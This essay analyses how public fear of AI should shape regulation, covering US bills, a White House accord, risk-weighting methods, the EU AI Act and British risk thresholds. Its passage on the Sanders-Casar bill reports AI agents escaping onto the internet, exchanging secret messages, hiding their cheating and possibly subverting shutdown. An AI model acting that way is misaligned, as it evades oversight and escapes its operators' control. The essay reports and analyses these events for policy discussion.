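In the United States, 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, say AI is developing too fast, and only 8 percent say it is developing too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). But majorities of this size often don't get the policy changes they want. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) examined 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002 and found that even when about 80 percent of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43 percent of the time.

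Salience, or how much an issue is on people's minds, explains some of this. Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, compared opinion and law on 39 policies across the American states. The law matched the majority's view only about half the time, but more often on salient issues. A person can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and never think of it when voting. In the German survey, 77 percent of respondents had not heard of the EU rules they were asked to judge.

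Data centres are more salient, because people can see the buildings and worry about their electricity bills. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that opposition to them has united Sanders, a left-wing senator, with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Such opposition can win a local planning fight without producing a law on how companies test their models.

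Companies follow AI bills more closely than most voters do. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. Spending on this scale shows that both sides think the law is worth fighting over. But Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the richer side did not reliably win. The most common result was no change, which favors opponents of new rules.

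The record on AI is mixed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for the largest models and let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Lobbying may have influenced him, but he also argued that the bill targeted large models whether or not they were put to risky uses. A year later he signed a narrower transparency law. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws for ten years, a major defeat for the industry. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal officials to challenge such laws in court.

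Voters split less along party lines on AI than members of Congress do. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between left-right ideology and support for AI regulation. In Germany, support for legal requirements was 94 percent on the left and 88 percent on the right. But a party that controls the legislature can keep a popular bill from reaching a vote, especially if a president from the same party opposes it.

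Rivalry between countries gives leaders another reason not to act. Even a government whose voters all want slower AI may refuse to slow down alone, because it alone would bear the disadvantages while its rivals kept going. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI. An international agreement would address the problem, but the American and Chinese publics, whose governments would have to agree, are among the least interested in one. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the Chinese preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

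### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and presented it on 23 September. Their summary of the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems permanently. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

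Dread is prominent in the sponsors' case. Sanders compared a possible AI disaster to Chernobyl and to a global pandemic. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, quotes Sanders warning of "potentially cataclysmic results" and Casar of "potential deadly consequences". Individuals could also face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors liken to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

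Control is even more prominent in the arguments and in the bill's provisions. The announcement describes how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet in July and sent each other secret messages, and how the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The new department would supervise the removal of abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands". These concerns are about operators' control over their systems and society's control over the operators. Neither Sanders nor Casar argued for more personal control, which the psychometric studies measured.

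The sponsors blame people rather than the AI itself. They call the companies' leaders "AI oligarchs" and accuse the companies of breaking promises to stop if their safeguards fell behind. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty". Experiments have found, however, that people do blame an AI system that chooses to commit a crime.

Sanders had used the language of catastrophe before the July incidents. In March, he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress protected the public from AI. The bill's findings quote Elon Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon" and a warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section*, 2026). Much of the most frightening language about AI thus came from people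 who sell it. The July incidents gave Sanders new examples but can't be the original reason for the alarm.

The superintelligence bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on far milder rules. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but some people who share the sponsors' concerns thought it went too far. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supported an AI agency and was open to a temporary pause, but opposed a permanent ban.

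The definitions are a more practical problem. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection has merit, although Reason is a libertarian magazine and could be expected to dislike the bill. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive humans, and the agents in Sanders's own example had hidden their cheating. A broad definition makes sense to someone who thinks the next model might be the fatal one, but it also gives every company and user of current AI a reason to oppose the bill.

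By November, Casar was calling for the next Congress to prioritize a narrower measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI. Sanders took a broader position, calling AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, six days after Sanders and Casar presented their bill, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results.

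Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, but the reported terms barely reflect those fears. "Control" appears as a management procedure. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions protections against unintended access to systems, which seems to be a response to the escaped agents. The terms assign no blame for those incidents and set no penalty for a company that breaks its word. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, said the companies would be "policing each other".

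Trump's choice of words also made the subject sound somewhat less threatening. He prefers "superintelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" makes it "sound fake", and he has told federal agencies to use the new term. The White House now refers to AI in general by the name of the technology that Sanders and Casar want to outlaw.

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord leaves open whether Congress should later turn its steps into law. For now, the companies regulate themselves, and Trump continues to back new data centres despite local objections.

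The accord is close to the opposite of what Americans chose in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, where they preferred safety to innovation and governments to firms. It may still satisfy many worried voters, because perceived risk had little to do with who people wanted to make the rules. A president can therefore respond to alarm about AI by promising safety while leaving the companies in charge. We don't know whether the accord does satisfy these voters. The AP-NORC poll, published nine days later, covered the pace of AI, so it can't show what people thought of the accord.

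### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), outside evaluators would examine AI models but would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws.

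Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The episode is a rare look at lobbying at an earlier stage than the public usually sees, and the public reaction changed at least the company's stated position. A company may well be sincere in asking for regulation and still prefer rules it finds acceptable.

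Sanders and Casar treat a possible catastrophe as a reason to ban a technology before anyone can prove the danger. Anthropic's draft bill instead requires the government to prove the danger of catastrophe before it can act, which would be hard to do in court with no past AI catastrophe to point to. The power to block a model would also do little about fraud, biased hiring or job losses, which worry people more than extinction does.

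## What a proportionate AI rule should take from public fear

The American bills differ on how much proof of danger a government needs before it restricts AI. Choosing between them requires a standard for how strict a rule should be and a view on whether public alarm should make it stricter.

A *proportionate rule* imposes a burden that fits the harm it prevents and goes no further than needed. European courts test this in three steps, asking whether a measure can achieve its aim, whether a less restrictive measure would achieve it equally well, and whether the burden is excessive for the benefit. For example, a city could ban facial recognition in shops to stop it from misidentifying shoppers as thieves, but the ban would fail the second step if requiring guards to check each match themselves worked just as well.

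Cost-benefit analysis compares costs and benefits in money. If the checks cost shops $3 million a year and prevent 500 wrongful stops, they are justified if preventing each stop is worth more than $6,000. This makes the trade-off explicit, but it can't settle whether some treatment is wrong regardless of the savings. A review of *Risk and Reason* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues for this reason that cost-benefit analysis is necessary for policy but not sufficient. The legal test can take more account of rights, but it gives judges no fixed way to weigh a burden against a benefit.

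### Fears that ignore probability

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known case for shielding regulators from public fear. His *Probability Neglect* (2002) argues that people feeling strong emotions focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little attention to how likely it is. A cautious person might pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900, but it would be a mistake for the same person to pay as much when the chance is 1 in 100,000. In one experiment, people read a vivid description of cancer from arsenic in drinking water, and the amount they would pay to remove the risk did not vary even when the risk was ten times as large.

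Sunstein thinks people can ignore probability but pay more attention to it when they see the burdens of safety measures. Frequent flyers, for example, are less willing than other people to put up with expense and queues to reduce a tiny risk of an air disaster.

Voters' neglect of probability can spread to agencies, and Sunstein thinks American courts already partly guard against this. In 1980 the Supreme Court required the workplace safety agency to show a "significant" risk before regulating a toxic substance. In 1991 an appeals court struck down the Environmental Protection Agency's asbestos ban because its costs were out of proportion to its benefits.

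In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who later joined the Supreme Court, described a cycle in which public alarm, reactions in Congress and uncertain science push up spending on small risks. To break it, he proposed that a small group of career officials, with enough prestige and independence to resist political pressure, set priorities across agencies.

### Fears that express values

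The law professor Dan Kahan called Sunstein's account of the public the "irrational weigher model" in *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (Balkinization, 2005). *Fear of Democracy* (2005), which Kahan wrote with Slovic and two others, argues instead that people form beliefs about risk that reflect and reinforce their cultural worldviews, a process it calls *cultural cognition*. Someone who distrusts big business may see a nuclear plant as dangerous partly because of who owns it. If fears express a view of the good society, experts who overrule those fears also overrule that view.

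Slovic had made a related argument in *Perception of risk* without relying on worldviews. Lay people sometimes lack information, but their idea of risk includes legitimate concerns, such as fairness and consent, that annual death counts leave out.

Sunstein replied in 2006 that cultural cognition, at least where it produces beliefs about facts, is largely a product of *bounded rationality*, the limits of human reasoning. He argued that officials should respect people's values, but that "it is hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact" (quoted in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, 2016). Kahan and Slovic answered in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006) that a real commitment to democracy forbids officials from simply dismissing popular perceptions.

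Kahan's group spent the next decade testing Sunstein's reply. If careless thinking causes disputes over risk, people who reason more carefully should agree more with experts and with one another. In several surveys, however, the people most inclined to reason carefully were the most polarized on climate change, fracking and carrying concealed handguns.

These surveys are good evidence that better reasoning alone won't end such disputes, but weak evidence that regulators should adopt the public's factual beliefs. When two groups of careful reasoners disagree about whether the climate is warming, at least one is wrong, and a false belief doesn't become a value because someone reasoned cleverly to reach it. Cultural cognition also seems to explain less about AI so far, since Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between left-right ideology and support for AI regulation. Slovic's older argument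 about fairness and consent applies to AI whether or not people divide along cultural lines.

Sunstein's *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003) argues that fear is itself a harm and leads to further harms, so a government should reduce even unjustified fear if doing so does more good than harm. That seems right, but tightening rules to reduce fear is risky. If frightening the public reliably leads to stricter laws, campaigners and companies will have a reason to do it. A regulator should try better information first where it would calm people just as well.

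The two sides are closer than their language suggests, since Sunstein accepts that values matter and Kahan and Slovic don't deny that people make mistakes. They disagree about how far anyone can separate values from mistakes, and about who gets to do it.

### Sorting the ingredients of fear

One way to try is to take each thing that alarms people about a hazard and ask what it should change in a rule.

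| Source of alarm | Kind | What a regulator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic potential | Evidence about harm | Estimate the size and probability of the worst outcomes |
| Irreversibility | Evidence about harm | Act earlier, because nobody can undo the damage |
| Imposed exposure | Value | Let people refuse, or require more safety |
| Unfair distribution | Value | Protect or compensate the people who bear the risk |
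| No one answerable | Value | Name someone who must explain the harm and pay for it |
| Vividness | Neither | Check whether less striking harms are larger |
| A machine culprit, when outcomes are equal | Neither | Hold machines and people to the same safety standard |

Evidence changes the estimate of expected harm, and would matter even to an official who felt no fear. An accident's signal potential counts as evidence too. A value changes how much society should give up to prevent a harm of a given size. To tell a value from a passing reaction, a regulator can ask whether people still hold it after they have seen the figures and learned what they would have to give up.

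AI autonomy has no separate row because its effect depends on the case. If operators can't stop an autonomous system in time, its autonomy raises expected harm, and the estimate should include that increase. Adding a further penalty because the system acts by itself would then count the same danger twice.

### Three hard cases

Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians each year, and that driverless cars would kill 20 people in cars and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 50. The fact that a machine is driving adds nothing, but the pedestrians have a fair complaint, because they face more danger so that other people can travel more safely. If *w* is the weight of a pedestrian's death compared with a passenger's, the two options are equally bad when:

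80 + 20*w* = 20 + 30*w*, so *w* = 6

A regulator would prefer human drivers only if it counted a pedestrian's death as more than six times as bad as a passenger's. Few people would defend that weighting. The complaint is a much better argument for lower speeds near crossings than for a ban.

In the second case, a program that recommends prison sentences makes exactly as many mistakes as a judge. The sorting excludes the objection that a machine made the decision, but a defendant may be able to question a judge's reasons and get none from the program. A right to an explanation and an appeal would address the complaint that no one is answerable for the decision.

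Some people would still object after that, because they believe only another person should be able to take away someone's freedom. The table lists this objection under "neither", which is premature if how the court decides matters in itself. A legislature could reasonably adopt the belief as a value, provided it admits that decisions will be less accurate in cases where the program is more accurate than a person.

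In the third case, one teenager comes to harm after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. The story's vividness is no reason to regulate, but the case may still be evidence, because millions of people use the same model and any fault in it could affect many of them. Investigators can search for similar conversations to find out whether the case is a rare accident or one of thousands.

### A hundred deaths or a million

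Catastrophic potential is the hardest ingredient to weigh. Compare a hazard that kills 100 people a year in separate accidents with one that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people at once. Their expected deaths are equal:

100 × 1 = 100 deaths a year

1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 deaths a year

Some analysts give large accidents extra weight by raising the deaths in each event to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.2, the scores are:

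separate accidents: 100 × 1^1.2 = 100

catastrophe: 1,000,000^1.2 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 1,585

A regulator who used these scores would spend up to 16 times as much on preventing the catastrophe. The result is very sensitive to the exponent. An exponent of 1.1 gives the catastrophe a score of about 398, while an exponent of 2 gives it 100 million. An exponent of 2 has a precedent in the Netherlands, which has used a guideline for hazardous plants under which an accident ten times as deadly must be 100 times as rare.

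Raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.2 means treating a million deaths as though they were nearly 16 million. That could be justified if the catastrophe also destroyed hospitals, food supplies or governments, causing further harm as bad as almost 15 million more deaths. Where analysts can estimate this harm, they should add it directly, because it would differ greatly between, say, a pandemic and a dam failure. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, which a count of deaths leaves out.

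The other possible justification is a value judgment that society should avoid disasters it might not recover from, even if this means accepting somewhat more deaths from ordinary accidents. The public may not share this judgment for smaller disasters. Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, found that people put about 50 percent more value on preventing a death on the London Underground than one on the roads. The premium came from features such as passengers' lack of control, not from the number of people who might die together. But a train crash kills far fewer than a million people, so the finding may not apply to disasters of that size.

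One can also object to any exponent above 1 because it in effect gives a person who dies alone less protection than a person who dies in a catastrophe, though each loses as much. The score also depends on what counts as an event. If one faulty medical program causes all 100 separate deaths, an analyst could call them a single event, which would raise their score from 100 to 100^1.2, or about 251.

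### Overreaction without an accident record

Critics of nuclear fear can compare it with a record of about one severe accident for every 8,000 years of reactor operation, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. Nuclear engineers can also estimate the chance of a meltdown by combining the failure rates of a reactor's parts. Modern AI models don't divide neatly into parts with known failure rates, and can fail in new ways (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025). *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, the same paper, suggests estimating risks in broad bands, such as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, so someone who overestimates a risk several times over could still be within the band.

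Expert opinion is the main substitute for a track record. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 AI risks. They estimated each risk's chance of becoming catastrophic within five years, first assuming no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective ones.

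| Risk | No new measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Even with practical measures, all 24 had at least a 5 percent chance. Saeri and colleagues say many risk frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance over five years as "intolerable".

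But "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, or 100 times the financial threshold. The experts may often have had expensive cyberattacks in mind rather than mass death. The probabilities for the 24 headings also can't be added or multiplied together, because one disaster could fall under several of them.

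The panel may be more worried than AI experts in general, since some members volunteered and each judged only the risks they knew well. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower probabilities, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030, but for much worse outcomes, such as 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of expert beliefs, not measured frequencies.

Suppose the catastrophe would kill a million people. A 0.01 percent chance of it over five years equals 20 expected deaths a year, and a 12 percent chance equals 24,000. The same level of public alarm could be excessive if the chance is 0.01 percent and too low if it is 12 percent.

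Close study of particular models doesn't remove the uncertainty. In October 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. That reason for reassurance will stop holding as the models improve. METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

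Sunstein makes an exception for cases where people can't assign probabilities to outcomes. They may then do well to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. The critique of public fear therefore applies best to hazards with good statistics and has much less force against fear of an AI catastrophe. But the exception doesn't automatically favour a ban, because a ban also has a worst case, such as a pandemic that the banned AI system would have stopped. A regulator still has to judge how plausible each worst case is, even if only to within a factor of ten.

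### The EU AI Act

European lawmakers had to make such judgments when they wrote the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Recital 26* calls for "a proportionate and effective set of binding rules", and the Act matches its rules to the intensity and scope of the risk. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the four tiers that result. The last column of the table applies the sorting to these tiers.

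| Tier | Examples | Main rule | Ingredients of fear that could justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring | Ban | Imposed exposure, unfair distribution |
| High | Software for hiring or credit decisions | Risk management, records and human oversight | Imposed exposure, no one answerable |
| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Disclosure | Imposed exposure, since people can't avoid an AI they don't recognise |
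| Minimal | Spam filters | Almost no duties | None |

The tiers fit the sorting fairly well, because the strictest rules apply to the systems people have the least power to refuse. Two new bans also fit. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, the Act has since 2 December 2026 prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The subject provokes outrage, but the bans would be proportionate even without it, because the victims never agreed to the exposure and banning these systems sacrifices almost nothing of value.

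The tiers reflect the size of the harm less precisely. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, yet it assigns most systems to a tier by their purpose. A hiring program that sees 50 applicants a year can face much the same duties as one that sees five million. The Act makes exceptions for some narrow tasks, and lawmakers have since trimmed the high-risk tier. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that a "safety component", a category that can make a system high-risk, should include only AI that could affect the health and safety of people or property.

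The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) argues that this category is inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach.

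The objection has some force, because the amount of computing is a crude guide to danger and the duties apply whatever people use the model for. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous because of what it can do, and waiting to see how people use it would be a bad way to prevent irreversible harm. The experts in the Delphi study also gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for preventing harm, although they considered users and the wider public the most exposed.

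A voluntary code of practice gives developers more detail about these duties. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the code's four systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The features used to select systemic risks include how fast the harm would spread, whether it would cascade and whether anyone could reverse it. These features are all evidence about harm, and they do not include how much the public dreads a risk.

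### British limits and thresholds for frontier AI

British safety regulators have long used numbers to decide how much risk to tolerate. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive generally treats an industrial risk as unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

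The British system also allows for dread, explicitly and within limits. The 2001 guidance valued preventing a cancer death at twice the figure for preventing a road death, because the regulator thought people would pay more to avoid dying of cancer. Anyone can see the size of that adjustment and dispute it, which is much harder when an official is just more cautious about hazards that alarm people.

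A limit for each individual can miss catastrophic potential almost entirely. Take the Delphi panel's 12 percent over five years, which is about 2.5 percent a year, and again assume a million deaths. For any one of the world's 8 billion people, the yearly risk is:

0.025 × 1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 3 in a million

That is well within the tolerable range. But the guidance also sets a separate limit for large accidents. The yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people should be no more than 1 in 5,000. A chance of 2.5 percent is 125 times that. The comparison is rough because the limit was meant for a single industrial site, not a worldwide industry, but it shows why rules for AI would need a limit on catastrophes as well as on each person's risk.

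Setting a numerical risk limit for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, is easier than showing that a company has met it. Ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only a yearly chance above 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The limit would also have to cover the whole industry. If each model were allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and 20 models independently reached that limit, the combined risk would be about 1 in 500 a year.

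*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using a limit on risk mainly to help set limits on capabilities, which are easier to test. A regulator might set a maximum acceptable chance of an engineered pandemic, then work out how much a model could help an amateur before the chance exceeded that limit. The second step still relies on judgment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that companies' safety practices often conflict with established risk management.

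For now, a numerical threshold is most useful for making a government state its values. An official who proposes a limit of 1 in a million has to explain why 1 in 10,000 isn't strict enough, and the answer will show how much extra weight the official gives to catastrophe.

### Harms without an incident

A regulator who follows public fear will tend to miss scattered harms that no single incident reveals. Suppose a hiring program processes a million applications a year and wrongly rejects one more applicant in every hundred than a careful recruiter would. That is 10,000 extra wrongful rejections. The people rejected won't know to complain, so someone has to look for the harm, for example by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in sex or ethnic background.

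The AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk, but applicants will have to wait for most of the protection. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, postponed the rules for such systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside products to 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the technical standards they need before the duties began. That is sensible, because a duty nobody knows how to meet can cost a lot and protect few people. Still, the Commission's powers over the largest models began on schedule, while the rules for hiring, credit and other everyday decisions were delayed.

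Asking experts instead of the public may not fully solve the problem. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their severity scale may have been easier to apply to sudden security failures than to gradual social changes. Routine audits would help more, as would requiring companies to publish their systems' error rates for different groups of people. Both would produce evidence about slow harms whether or not anyone feared them.
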